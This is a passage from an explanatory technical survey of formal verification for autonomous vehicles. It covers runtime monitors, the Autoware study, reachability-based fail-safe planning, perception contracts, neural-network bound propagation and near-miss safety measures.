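Decisions that look safe for a few cars can conflict when there are more. Suppose one car is about to merge just ahead of a second car, and a third is about to merge just behind the second. If cars had to make room for merging cars, the second car would have to slow down and speed up at the same time. In Loos and colleagues' model, a car may enter a lane only where the gaps ahead and behind are already safe, so no other car has to make room. A car changing lanes counts as being in both until it has finished.

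The motorway proof proceeds in stages, from two cars to a full lane, then to a lane with cars joining and leaving, and finally to several lanes. An engineer who changes the cruise control therefore has to redo only the two-car proof. The result also rules out the pile-ups that can occur when small reaction delays add up along a line of cars, because each car can stop no matter what the cars ahead of it do.

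In the model, a car responds instantly to a new acceleration command, and every car receives accurate measurements within the reaction time. Loos and colleagues left sensor errors and curved lanes to later work. They also assumed that every car runs the verified controller, so the motorway theorem does not apply to one automated car among human drivers. The two-car result is more useful in that case because the leader can drive freely within its physical limits.

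### Comparing software with the model

Working driving software is very different from a short hybrid program. One way to connect the two is to derive the model from the software, and Selvaraj showed how to do this automatically on a small scale. Another is to keep the simple model and check during the drive that the software's behavior matches it.

ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, produces such checks from a proved model. Each check is a runtime monitor, a formula in ordinary arithmetic that a program can evaluate while the car drives. ModelPlex also produces a proof that the formula matches the model. Fulton and Platzer describe two types of monitor.

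A controller monitor compares the values just before and just after a decision, and is true if the controller in the model could have made the same decision. For the braking example, it accepts a decision in two cases:

- The new acceleration is A, and G holds.
- The new acceleration is −B, and the car can still stop before the obstacle.

The monitor doesn't depend on how the software reached its decision, so it works equally well for a neural network. But it accepts only what the model allows. This model contains just two accelerations, so the monitor would reject a gentle 1 m/s² even on an empty road. A practical model has to allow a range of accelerations, as the model of Loos and colleagues does.

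A model monitor also checks that the car moved as the equations predict. If the car in the table brakes at 1.5 s, then half a second later it should be moving at 10 m/s, 17 m from the obstacle. If it is on ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², it will instead be moving at 12 m/s, 16.5 m from the obstacle, and the monitor will report a mismatch. That is too late to prevent a crash, because the car now needs 36 m to stop and will hit the obstacle at about 32 km/h. Fulton and Platzer accept that the guarantee no longer holds when the car departs from the model, unless the size of the departure has a known limit.

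Real measurements never match a prediction exactly, so the monitor also allows for the disturbance. If the disturbance can be anything from −1 to 1 m/s², the monitor accepts any speed from 9.5 to 10.5 m/s after that half-second of braking. A wider range causes fewer false alarms, but the car must then keep a larger distance because the proof has to assume weaker braking.

### The Autoware study

Earlier studies had applied ModelPlex to autonomous vehicles only in simple simulators. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applied the same idea to Autoware, an open-source driving system that researchers and companies use on real vehicles. The study covers Autoware's path follower, which receives a series of waypoints from the planner, each with a position, direction and speed, and turns them into steering and acceleration commands.

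Ishii first wrote a detailed model of the path follower, but its trigonometric functions make proofs difficult in KeYmaera X. The proofs therefore use a simpler model, adapted from earlier work by Bohrer and colleagues on ground robots. It gives the waypoint's position relative to the vehicle, x metres ahead and y metres to the left. As the vehicle drives, the waypoint moves towards the vehicle along an arc in these coordinates.

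Autoware steers towards a waypoint x metres ahead and y metres to the left along an arc of curvature 2y / (x² + y²). For a waypoint 10 m ahead and 1 m to the left, the arc has a radius of 50.5 m. The simpler model instead allows any curvature that keeps the waypoint within a set tolerance of the arc. With a tolerance of 0.2 m, it allows any left turn with a radius between about 42 and 63 m. It also allows any acceleration within fixed limits that leaves enough distance to reach the target speed. The model can therefore cover the behaviour of many different controllers.

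Ishii proved two properties of this model in KeYmaera X:

- The vehicle always stays within the position tolerance of the arc, and whenever it is within that tolerance of the waypoint, its speed is within the speed tolerance.
- From any state the vehicle can get into, if it is moving forward and the waypoint is still ahead, some sequence of accelerations brings it to the waypoint within both tolerances.

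Bohrer and colleagues had already proved similar properties, but Ishii had to rewrite the proofs because recent versions of KeYmaera X no longer support some of the commands the originals used. Proof files therefore need maintenance, although Hasuo is right that, mathematically, a proved rule never needs another proof.

A separate argument, written by hand, links the simpler model to the detailed one. If a stretch of driving starts in a suitable state and every steering and acceleration command meets the model's conditions, the simpler model covers all of the detailed model's behavior on that stretch. Ishii then changed Autoware to record the values needed to check these conditions and wrote the monitor by hand rather than generating it with ModelPlex.

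The tests used a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. Ishii ran 163 driving tasks in each of two simulators: a simple one supplied with Autoware and AWSIM, which simulates the vehicle's physics in more detail. In each run, the vehicle started from rest, drove to a goal and stopped. A script divided the recordings into overlapping stretches, each ending at a waypoint. This produced about 2,700 stretches from the simple simulator and 2,000 from AWSIM. The script then checked each stretch with different tolerances:

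| Position tolerance | Speed tolerance | Simple: met all conditions and reached the waypoint | Simple: broke a condition and missed | AWSIM: met all conditions and reached the waypoint | AWSIM: broke a condition and missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 0.8 m/s | 63.9% | 20.1% | 43.7% | 39.8% |
| 0.2 m | 0.8 m/s | 83.9% | 5.7% | 77.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.8 m | 0.8 m/s | 84.9% | 3.8% | 80.7% | 5.6% |
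| 0.2 m | 0.2 m/s | 70.4% | 17.2% | 66.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.2 m | 3.2 m/s | 84.6% | 1.5% | 77.7% | 4.8% |

About a tenth of the remaining stretches started in an unsuitable state, and the rest broke a condition but still reached the waypoint. Every stretch that met all the conditions reached its waypoint, at every setting in both simulators.

Autoware often missed the waypoint when the tolerances were tight, and the monitor raised more false alarms when they were loose. Ishii found the best match at a position tolerance of 0.2 to 0.4 m and a speed tolerance of 0.8 m/s. At these settings, the monitor accepted more than 98% of the stretches that reached their waypoints in both simulators. These tolerances are fairly coarse estimates because each value tested was twice the one before.

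An engineer could use these figures in other safety calculations. If a planner has to leave 1.5 m when passing a cyclist and the car may be 0.4 m off its path, the planner should aim for 1.9 m. A car that is 0.8 m/s faster than planned at 50 km/h needs about 2.3 m more to stop under the original stopping rule's assumptions.

The tests found no missed waypoints, which is encouraging, but Ishii did not prove that none would be missed. The second property is that a suitable sequence of accelerations exists, and the monitor does not guarantee that Autoware will choose it. The results also leave out seven tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no recordings because planning or control failed. AWSIM runs tended to fail on bends with a radius of less than 5 m, for unclear reasons. The path follower may be least accurate in these situations.

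The study does not show that Autoware avoids collisions, which Ishii leaves to future work. The properties concern only how closely the vehicle follows its path, so a car could satisfy them and still hit a pedestrian on that path. The study did not verify perception or planning, test responses to other traffic, or use a real vehicle. It also covered only one of Autoware's two steering methods. The monitor analysed recordings after each run, although Ishii considers it fast enough to use during a drive.

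### Checking each manoeuvre before driving it

To avoid collisions, the car also has to consider what other road users might do. Planners usually plan for the most likely behavior. If the car ahead will probably keep its speed, a planner may choose a path that is safe only if it does.

Reachability analysis considers every possible movement instead. The reachable set of another vehicle at a given moment contains every position and speed it could have by then. Suppose another car is doing 10 m/s, can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s², and obeys a 50 km/h limit. The range of positions it could reach grows quickly:

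| Time from now | Shortest distance it could have travelled | Longest distance | Length of road it might occupy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 7.5 m | 12.4 m | 4.9 m |
| 2 s | 10.0 m | 26.3 m | 16.3 m |
| 3 s | 10.0 m | 40.2 m | 30.2 m |

If the automated car stays out of these areas, it cannot hit the other car as long as that driver stays within the limits. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. But a plan that looks several seconds ahead will often cross one of these areas, and a car that rejected every such plan would struggle to make progress.

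Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, check only the first part of the plan and attach an emergency manoeuvre to it. The method works as follows:

1. Any planner proposes a path.
2. The checker calculates every area that other road users could lawfully reach.
3. It finds the last moment on the proposed path at which the car could still brake or swerve to safety.
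4. It plans an emergency manoeuvre from that moment that avoids all those areas and ends in a safe state, such as a stop in a suitable place.
5. If this succeeds, the car may start on the new path. Otherwise, it continues with the last path that passed the check, including the emergency manoeuvre at the end.

The argument for safety is an induction like the one for RSS. The car starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. After that, it always has a verified manoeuvre available because it keeps the old one until it has a new one. In normal traffic it rarely carries out the emergency manoeuvre, since it usually verifies another path first.

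The emergency manoeuvre must leave the car in a state from which it can stay safe indefinitely. Working out every such state would take too long, so the checker uses two simpler conditions: the car has enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead, or enough to swerve into a neighbouring lane. At higher speeds, swerving needs less distance than stopping. With the limits that Pek and Althoff set for their test car, including gentle braking at 4 m/s², the car needs about 28 m to stop for a stationary obstacle from 50 km/h, but 17 m to swerve 3.5 m sideways. At 5 m/s, it needs 4.6 m to stop and 6.2 m to swerve. The checker tries braking first because passengers usually prefer it. When the car has to swerve, the checker limits braking because the tyres provide the grip for both. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total and the swerve uses 4.8 m/s², 6.4 m/s² remains for braking.

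The researchers carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they deliberately used a bad planner that chose random speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored a foam car in the lane. The test car accelerated to about 10 m/s before the checker's emergency manoeuvre took over and stopped it just short of the foam car. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the test car swerved onto the hard shoulder. In a third, a pedestrian entered the lane too late for the test car to stop, so the car swerved into the next lane. The pedestrian was a foam figure whose movements existed only in the software. The test car avoided a collision in every experiment. The checks took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three examples with reported times.

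To find out how often the checker would interfere with ordinary driving, Pek and Althoff recorded people driving a 17 km route near Munich and ran the checker on the recordings. In the drive with the most interventions, it accepted 98.36% of 6,157 checks and would have intervened in the other 101. The researchers examined each case by hand. Their percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Reason for intervening | Checks | Justified? |
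|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the car ahead | 26 | Yes |
| The car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| The software did not know a right-of-way rule | 33 | No |
| The optimisation software failed to find a manoeuvre | 14 | No |
| A vehicle ahead left the mapped area to park | 7 | No |

At that rate, the car would have spent roughly 12 seconds of a 23-minute drive on unnecessary interventions. The longest lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. The checker did not control the car in these drives, so the recordings cannot show how drivers behind would have reacted to sudden braking.

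Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff published a broader version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. They guaranteed "legal safety", meaning the car never causes an accident as long as everyone else obeys traffic law. They tested it in simulations based on recorded drives through Munich. Althoff told Tech Briefs that the checker prevented accidents without making the car drive worse. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) also reports user studies of an adaptive cruise control system, which suggest that passengers felt safer and more comfortable with the checker.

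Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other people will behave sensibly. Their own guarantee makes a similar assumption, that other people will behave lawfully, although it covers many more possible movements. It also depends on the numbers used to describe those movements. In the driving experiments, the software used a maximum pedestrian speed of 2 m/s. A person running at 10 km/h covers 2.8 m/s and could leave the predicted area within a second or two, in which case the guarantee would not cover them even though the calculation was correct.

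Researchers have since combined reachable sets with other methods. *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, a 2023 review by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, lists work that applies reachable sets to RSS. It also describes a newer alternative, the control barrier function, which is a quantity that is positive when the car is safe and that the controller must never let fall below zero. The quantity 2BD − v² in the braking proof is a simple example. Some recent methods weaken the guarantee to save computation. MakSafe, by Labzhaniia and colleagues, for example, considers only one future for each vehicle instead of everything it might do.

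### A verified checker around a learned planner

In the experiment with the deliberately bad planner, the safety argument relied on the checker, the emergency manoeuvre and the model of other road users, but not on the planner. If a car's planner is a neural network, engineers can therefore leave it unverified and verify the much smaller program that decides whether to carry out its proposals.

The checker can also restrict the network's actions during training. Fulton and Platzer's Justified Speculative Control does this for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. While the model monitor confirms that the car is moving as predicted, the learner can take only actions that the controller monitor accepts. If the model is accurate, the car never enters an unsafe state, either during training or under the finished planner.

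If the model monitor detects a mismatch, the basic method lets the learner choose any action, because the proof no longer identifies which actions are safe. A refined version rewards the learner for bringing the car back to behaviour that the model predicts. In experiments, the learner quickly returned to states that the proof covers, but the method does not guarantee this.

Fulton and Platzer also suggest using several models at once and obeying the monitors of every model that observations have not yet ruled out. A car that did not know whether the road was icy would not need to guess. It could obey the monitors for both a dry-road and an icy-road model, driving slowly at first, until its own braking showed which model was right.

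In the online dispute over RSS, one reader objected that such a checker would either severely restrict the car's driving or allow unproven actions. A defender of RSS replied that most of the rules only limit the car's speed, that a lane change needs just a short distance formula, and that right of way is simple once the car recognises the situation. The fifth rule, on avoiding avoidable crashes, is the hardest to check, but the guarantee that the car will not be at fault does not depend on it.

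The Munich results support the reply. A checker that accounts for every lawful movement of other road users accepted more than 98% of ordinary human driving, and nearly half of its interventions were justified. The formulas for following another car are also short enough that several teams have proved them independently.

But the most common unnecessary intervention in those results supports the objection. In 33 checks, the software lacked the rule that another driver had to give way, so it prepared for that driver to pull out. Adding the rule would remove most of these interventions, but the car would then rely on the other driver to give way, and the proof would no longer cover a driver who does not.

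It is harder to choose what to assume about pedestrians. If a checker allows for a person at the kerb stepping out at any moment, the original stopping rule would require the car to slow to about 19 km/h when it is 5 m away and to 6 km/h at 1 m. If the checker instead assumes, as RSS does, that people stay on the pavement, its proof does not apply to anyone who steps out.

The objection is therefore right that there is a trade-off, but the two bad outcomes are extremes, and engineers can set a point between them through the assumptions they choose. A few reasonable assumptions allow normal driving on a motorway, but on a crowded street a car can keep up with traffic only if engineers assume a good deal about what people will do. A planner can ease this trade-off by learning to avoid proposals that the checker will reject, for example by slowing down early near a crowd, so that the checker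 rarely has to brake hard.

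## What the proofs assume about sensors, learned software and the world

A verified checker relies on the car's perception of the road. The braking proof uses the actual distance to the obstacle, but the software has only an estimate, often from a neural network that processes camera images. If the network fails to detect a person in the lane, the checker can approve a path through that person even though its calculation is correct.

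### No formula for a pedestrian

To verify the network by itself, an engineer would need a specification such as "detect every pedestrian". *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2020) uses an emergency braking system to explain why this is so hard to write. The specification would have to define each type of road user formally in terms of pixels, because the network receives nothing else. The paper's example image has 1,000 × 600 pixels, each with three colour values that can take 256 levels, so the number of possible images has more than four million digits. Nobody knows a rule about brightness and colour that identifies exactly the images showing a pedestrian, who might be wearing a raincoat or half hidden by a van, and an engineer who had such a rule could use it instead of the network.

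Machine-learning engineers use labelled examples instead of a formal specification. People mark the pedestrians in a large set of images, and the network should agree with them. The labels define the right answer only for those images, whereas a formal specification defines it for every possible input. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) describe the reverse problem in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, which is that nobody can say exactly which images a camera might record for a given arrangement of cars and people.

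Requirements for the whole car can be easier to write, as Dalrymple and colleagues argue. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) therefore starts from the requirement that a car stay inside its lane, and works out how wrong the perception network can be before the car leaves the lane.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a bound on the network's errors that is tight enough to keep the car safe. Let x be the true state of the car and the road, and M(x) the set of estimates that the contract allows in that state. The contract also needs an invariant, as in the braking proof: a set of safe states that the car should never leave. It has to meet two conditions:

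- **Conformance:** in every state in the invariant, and in all the weather and light that the contract covers, the network's estimate is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives, its action keeps the car in the invariant.

Engineers can prove correctness with the usual methods because it concerns only the controller and the car's motion. Astorga and colleagues accept that nobody can prove conformance without the missing specification of images, so engineers have to test it instead.

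For the car approaching the kerb, suppose the contract allows the software to overstate the clear distance by at most 2 m. If r is the reported distance and c the true one, then r − 2 ≤ c. The car now follows a stricter rule:

0.5v + v²/12 + 2 ≤ r.

Subtracting 2 from both sides shows that the stopping distance is at most r − 2, and therefore at most c. The original proof now covers every error within the bound. At 50 km/h, the car needs a reported distance of 25 m instead of 23 m. Without the extra 2 m, a car whose sensor reported 23 m when only 21 m was clear would reach the person at about 18 km/h. The margin reduces the permitted speed more at close range. With 10 m reported, the car may travel at 26 km/h instead of 30 km/h.

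The remaining step is to measure how often the bound holds. Engineers can drive with a more accurate instrument on board and count the images in which the software overstates the distance by more than 2 m. If this happens in 3 images out of 1,000, at ten images a second, there are 108 violations an hour. An isolated violation will rarely matter, because the next image can correct it after the car has travelled another 1.4 m. But 30 in a row, while the car approaches someone in dark clothing, could be fatal. The average rate does not distinguish isolated violations from consecutive ones. Missing a pedestrian also violates the bound. If the person is 12 m ahead and the software reports 60 m, the error is 48 m.

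Such tests can reveal dangers that counting crashes would miss. A 5 m error on an empty road hurts nobody, but it violates the contract and shows that the same car might hit someone on a busier street. Astorga and colleagues make a similar point about a car that stays safe on a dry road despite an error that could make it unsafe on a wet one.

### Choosing and testing the bound

Hsieh and colleagues derive the bound from the safety requirement. They fit a simple formula to the network's average error, then find the largest range of errors around it that still keeps the car in its lane. In simulations, the network's errors fell within this range more than 90% of the time in some conditions, but often fell outside it in others. The poor results suggest where the designers should restrict the operational design domain.

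The bound can also come from measured errors. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, use a statistical method that needs no model of the network. In the simplest version, an engineer collects 999 errors and sorts them from smallest to largest. The next error has at least a 99% chance of being no larger than the 990th. For 99% confidence over 100 successive estimates, the simplest approach requires 99.99% for each one, which takes at least 9,999 measurements and usually gives a much looser bound.

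Geng and colleagues tighten the error bounds by letting them vary with the car's state, since images may blur at high speed, for example. They then calculate every position the car could reach with errors inside those bounds. In a case study of a one-tenth-scale racing car, this gave much smaller ranges of possible positions than an earlier method whose bounds varied only with time. But the statistics assume that new drives resemble the measured ones, so bounds based on summer drives are not guaranteed to hold in snow.

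Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested a contract on a simulated car that kept its lane and followed another vehicle. The car used two neural networks, YOLO to detect the vehicle ahead and LaneNet to detect the lane. The 54 test scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. Five of the weather settings were deliberately severe, with fog and rain.

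The car was safe in all 54 scenarios when it had perfect information from the simulator, but in only the nine clear-weather scenarios when it used the networks. In the other 45 scenarios with the networks, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane.

A moving car has only an estimate of its true state, so Miao and colleagues then used the contract in reverse to find which true states might have produced that estimate. The car acts as if the most dangerous of these candidates were the true state. If the software estimates a distance of 25 m and the true distance might be anything from 23 to 27 m, the car acts as if it were 23 m. They proved that this keeps the car safe as long as the true state is always among the candidates. They trained another network to produce the candidates, using about 5,000 examples from three hours of simulated driving.

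This correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. The candidates included the true state for 91.2% of separate test data. In all 12 scenarios that stayed unsafe, the true state was sometimes missing, which violated the theorem's assumption but did not contradict the theorem itself. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller, and another controller had none, so the harm from a perception error seems to depend heavily on how the car reacts to it. The correction was not very cautious, since in the scenarios it made safe, the car took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect information.

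### What a proof about a neural network can show

Perception contracts treat the neural network as a black box, while neural-network verification examines the network's internal calculations, usually to prove that the output stays within limits for a defined set of input changes.

A common method, bound propagation, takes a range of inputs and calculates the range that each layer of the network could produce. Suppose s is the strength of the fog, from 0 to 1, and a tiny network has two units:

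- a = max(0, 2s − 1)
- b = max(0, 1 − 2s)

The network changes the steering by a + b. Each unit can produce anything from 0 to 1, so the simplest calculation gives a limit of 2. That limit is valid but too loose, because a and b are never positive together and the real maximum is 1. If the engineer splits the fog range at 0.5 and checks each half, one unit is zero throughout each half and the limit falls to 1. Practical tools use more refined bounds, which also usually get tighter when the range is narrower.

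The proof covers only the chosen set of inputs. Most studies let every pixel change by a small amount, and a proof over that set can rule out some deliberate attacks on the network. But *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) points out that this misses the structure of many real effects, such as the whole image shifting together when a camera tilts. A set large enough to include a night-time version of a daytime image will also include countless images that no camera could record.

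Stable output may also be wrong. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image would pass any test of stability.

The size of neural networks is another obstacle. Seshia and colleagues used networks with up to 60 million parameters in their braking example. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that even a small modern model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for existing verification tools. Hatfield-Dodds also warns against proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, because rounding errors cause faults in real models.

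### The steering study

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied bound propagation to end-to-end steering, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. For each of two simulated roads, a highway and an urban arterial road, they trained one network on clear images only and another on clear, foggy, night-time and low-sun images. The four networks were small, each with between 5,152 and 101,888 units like those in the example above. Each network controlled only the steering, while a separate program held the speed at 20 mph.

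To define a disturbance, the researchers captured a clear image and a disturbed image from exactly the same position. They then considered every blend of the two:

image(s) = clear + s × (disturbed − clear), with s from 0 to 1.

The analysis reduced thousands of changing pixels to a single number, divided that number's range into 16 parts, and calculated how far the steering could move from its clear-weather value in each part.

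The lane left 0.668 m (2.19 ft) on each side of a centred car. A constant steering error turns the car steadily, so its sideways drift grows with the square of time. An error of about 0.84° uses up the margin in 1.85 s. The researchers chose 1.85 s by observing when cars began to leave the lane on the highway, and reused it for the arterial road. They certified a network if its average steering change along the route stayed within 0.84°, even if the strength of the disturbance varied from place to place.

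They also drove each network three times in each condition. The clear-weather certificates are trivial because the steering change is zero by definition, which leaves 12 meaningful cases:

| Road and training images | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, all conditions | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
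| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, all conditions | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

In all five certified cases, the car stayed in its lane. Of the seven cases that were not certified, five matched a failure on the road. In the other two, the researchers found patterns of fog or darkness that would push the average steering beyond the limit. These patterns vary in strength from place to place so that every error pushes the car the same way, and real fog is unlikely to vary like this.

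Ghalan and colleagues stress how much one calculation covers. The arterial route has 133 checked positions, so trying ten strengths at each would mean 10¹³³ combinations. The task is easier than that number suggests because the test uses an average. The worst combination is therefore the worst strength at each position, and the program can find a limit for each position separately.

Averaging the steering error also weakens the guarantee. An error of 5° at ten positions in a row, about 140 m of road, would add only 0.4° to the average over 133 positions, but by the study's formula it would use up the lane margin in less than a second. The researchers had tried judging each network by its worst single image, but that rejected networks that drove well. An average over a few seconds of driving might be a better compromise.

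The certificate also allows the disturbance to use the entire lane margin, although the car is never perfectly centred. The arterial network trained on all conditions strayed 1.30 ft in clear weather. In low sun it strayed 2.19 ft, the full margin, and still had a certificate. The proof therefore bounds the average effect of the disturbance on steering, but the evidence that this bound keeps the car in its lane comes from the test drives.

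According to the study, a network can pass under the tested conditions and still fail under conditions between them. For the arterial network trained only on clear images, full-strength fog produced 69% of the permitted steering change, but a blend with s = 0.41 produced 101%. In low sun, the figures were 37% at full strength and 187% at s = 0.60, so a check at full strength alone would have certified the network in both cases.

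Ghalan and colleagues use these intermediate strengths to explain why the car left its lane. That explanation does not fit the test drives, which used the full-strength conditions, where the calculated change was within the limit. Perhaps a large error on one stretch did not show up in the average, or the car drifted to positions from which the researchers had captured no images. They plan more driving tests of the intermediate strengths, and will also have to use them to show that a blend affects the network as real thin fog would. They had already abandoned a realistic-looking mathematical fog model because the network reacted much more strongly to it than to the simulator's fog.

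The study's proofs do not cover other traffic, junctions, braking or real cameras. They also exclude rain, because the simulator draws it randomly. The study does use image changes that resemble the effects of weather instead of arbitrary pixel changes, and each case takes only minutes on one graphics processor.

### Where end-to-end driving stands

Current end-to-end systems are usually far more elaborate than these four networks. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, surveyed research up to June 2026. Many systems now build an internal map of the scene and output a path rather than a steering angle. The survey found that public evidence of their safety still consists mostly of benchmark scores, and that formal verification is much less developed. Each kind of test leaves something out:

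| Test | What it measures | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the planned path with a recorded human drive | How closely the system imitates people | Whether it can recover from its own mistakes |
| Score the plan in recorded traffic | Safety and progress with real sensor data | How other road users would react |
| Drive in an interactive simulator | Collisions, recovery and rule-breaking | Whether the results hold on real roads |

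The survey covers mainly published research, and Guan and colleagues caution that companies may have safety evidence that they do not publish.

They suggest placing a checker around the learned planner, much as Pek and Althoff did. This approach suits a system that outputs a path, since a program can compare the path with the positions of other road users. But those positions come from sensors and, usually, neural networks, so the checker still depends on perception.

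### Can anyone prove safety in an open world?

The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich made a more general objection in the online discussion of Manheim's post about RSS. Standard safety engineering deals with known hazards, such as a brake that fails at a known rate. A car on public roads also meets things its designers never considered, including new kinds of personal transport and animals that move unpredictably. To drive cautiously around them, the software must detect that they are unfamiliar. Dietterich thinks nobody can guarantee this, because a network may represent a new object the same way as a familiar one. Proving safety in an open world would require perfect knowledge of the limits of the system's knowledge, which he considers impossible.

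The 2 m contract has this weakness. Suppose the network has never seen a person lying on a low electric board and classifies the shape as a shadow. The distance it reports is wrong by 40 m, and it may still report high confidence. A runtime monitor cannot measure this error directly because it has no access to the true distance. Radar might reveal the error, but only if it detects the rider. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Dragos Margineantu of Boeing, who worked with Mitra on perception contracts for aircraft, warns that "most errors happen when we do things that we think we know".

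Andrew Dickson, a critic of proof-based plans for AI safety, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that models of the physical world are too rough to support strong guarantees. He cites the Perseverance Mars lander, for which engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults. The proof did not cover the physics of the landing, and by one estimate software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. For autonomous vehicles, Dickson expects at best guarantees about approximate behaviour over short periods. Hatfield-Dodds adds that after proving something about a world model, someone must still show that the model matches reality, and would rather engineers studied the specific dangers directly.

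Manheim agreed with Dietterich that nobody can prove safety in an open world in general, but defended the narrower aim of a car that does not cause accidents. Dietterich, the reader who suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", did not dismiss proofs. He proposed measuring progress by how far engineers can shrink the assumptions.

This reply works well for assumptions about the car itself. Engineers can measure the brakes and the response time, allow for the worst values, and recheck them as the car ages. Dickson's limit to short periods also matters less here, because stopping from 50 km/h takes under three seconds and the physics of braking is well understood. Engineers can also weaken the assumption by adding a second, independent sensor. If the car obeys the shorter of the two reported distances, only one sensor has to be within 2 m of the truth or report too short a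 distance.

Listing, testing and monitoring assumptions works less well for perception. Engineers can list "the reported distance is never more than 2 m too long" as an assumption, but they can test it only on objects and conditions they have thought of or encountered. Monitoring can detect a problem when sensors disagree, but not when they all miss the same person. No one can prove that the list of assumptions is complete. Seshia and colleagues, who favour formal methods, expect that some situations will always lack a provable guarantee, so they want systems that can also tolerate errors while running.

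Dietterich's objection therefore defeats the claim that a car is provably safe on public roads, but not the narrower claim that it will stop in time whenever its distance reading is accurate to within 2 m and its brakes perform as assumed. The narrower claim is useful even though the accuracy is uncertain, because engineers can count distance errors larger than 2 m, which are much more common than crashes. A fleet might drive for years without hitting a pedestrian, but a few weeks of measurements could show that its software often overstates distances by 3 m in the rain.

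## When a car satisfies the property and harm still follows

Counting distance errors is useful only if cars that make fewer of them also hurt fewer people. Every proxy property depends on a similar link to harm. Researchers can test this link with traffic data, and incident reports show how people can be hurt even when a car satisfies the property.

### Measuring near misses

Crashes are too rare to reveal quickly whether a junction or a driver is dangerous, so traffic researchers have long studied near misses. A surrogate safety measure is a number, calculated from how road users move, that stands in for the risk of a crash. Three are common:

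- Time to collision is the time left until two road users collide if neither changes speed or direction. A car that is 10 m behind another and 5 m/s faster has a time to collision of 2 s.
- Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a car reaches a crossing point 1.2 s after a cyclist has left it, the value is 1.2 s.
- Violation of a safe distance records how often, or by how much, a gap is shorter than a formula such as the RSS minimum.

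*How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) explains that researchers often picture traffic as a pyramid, with fatal crashes at the tip and less serious crashes and near misses below. *HERMES* (2026), a method for predicting conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, relies on the usual premise that near misses and crashes have related causes.

If the premise is right, researchers can estimate crashes from near misses. Suppose a junction has 1,000 encounters a year with a time to collision below 1.5 s, 100 below 1 s and 10 below 0.5 s. The number falls by a factor of ten each time the threshold drops by half a second, so extending the pattern to zero suggests about one crash a year. Extreme value theory provides a more careful version of this calculation. The estimate still fails if crashes have causes that near misses lack, such as a driver who never sees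 the other car and so never brakes.

### How well the measures predict crashes

*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares several risk measures on DeepAccident, a collection of simulated traffic situations, some of which end in a collision. The first column of results gives the chance that a measure rates a random collision as riskier than a random collision-free drive, based on 1,656 four-second clips. Guessing would score 0.5. The second column gives the rank correlation, across 6,630 collision-free clips, between the risk score and the hardest braking or swerving by either party, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

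| Measure | Tells collisions from safe drives | Correlation with evasive action |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | 0.529 | 0.363 |
| Learned score, trained on everyday driving | 0.567 | 0.070 |
| Learned score, retrained on DeepAccident | 0.662 | −0.001 |
| Post-encroachment time | 0.667 | −0.093 |
| Time to collision, projected forward | 0.685 | 0.274 |
| FutureRisk (Luo and colleagues' own) | 0.793 | 0.276 |

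The standard measures predict collisions only modestly well, and RSS is barely better than guessing. On average over all thresholds, 19.9% of the clips that RSS flagged were collisions, about the same share as in the whole collection. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a fixed safety distance that is too cautious and ignores the situation. The German motorway recordings suggest the same problem in real traffic, since tailgating was common in them and crashes are rare.

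This result means that an engineer can't use the number of RSS violations to forecast crashes. It doesn't contradict the RSS theorem, which concerns a car that responds properly whenever the gap becomes too short. The comparison scored gaps and speeds, and many drivers with a short gap don't crash. RSS did better than any other measure at ranking the collision-free clips by how hard someone had to brake or swerve, so it may be more useful for finding uncomfortable driving than for finding crashes.

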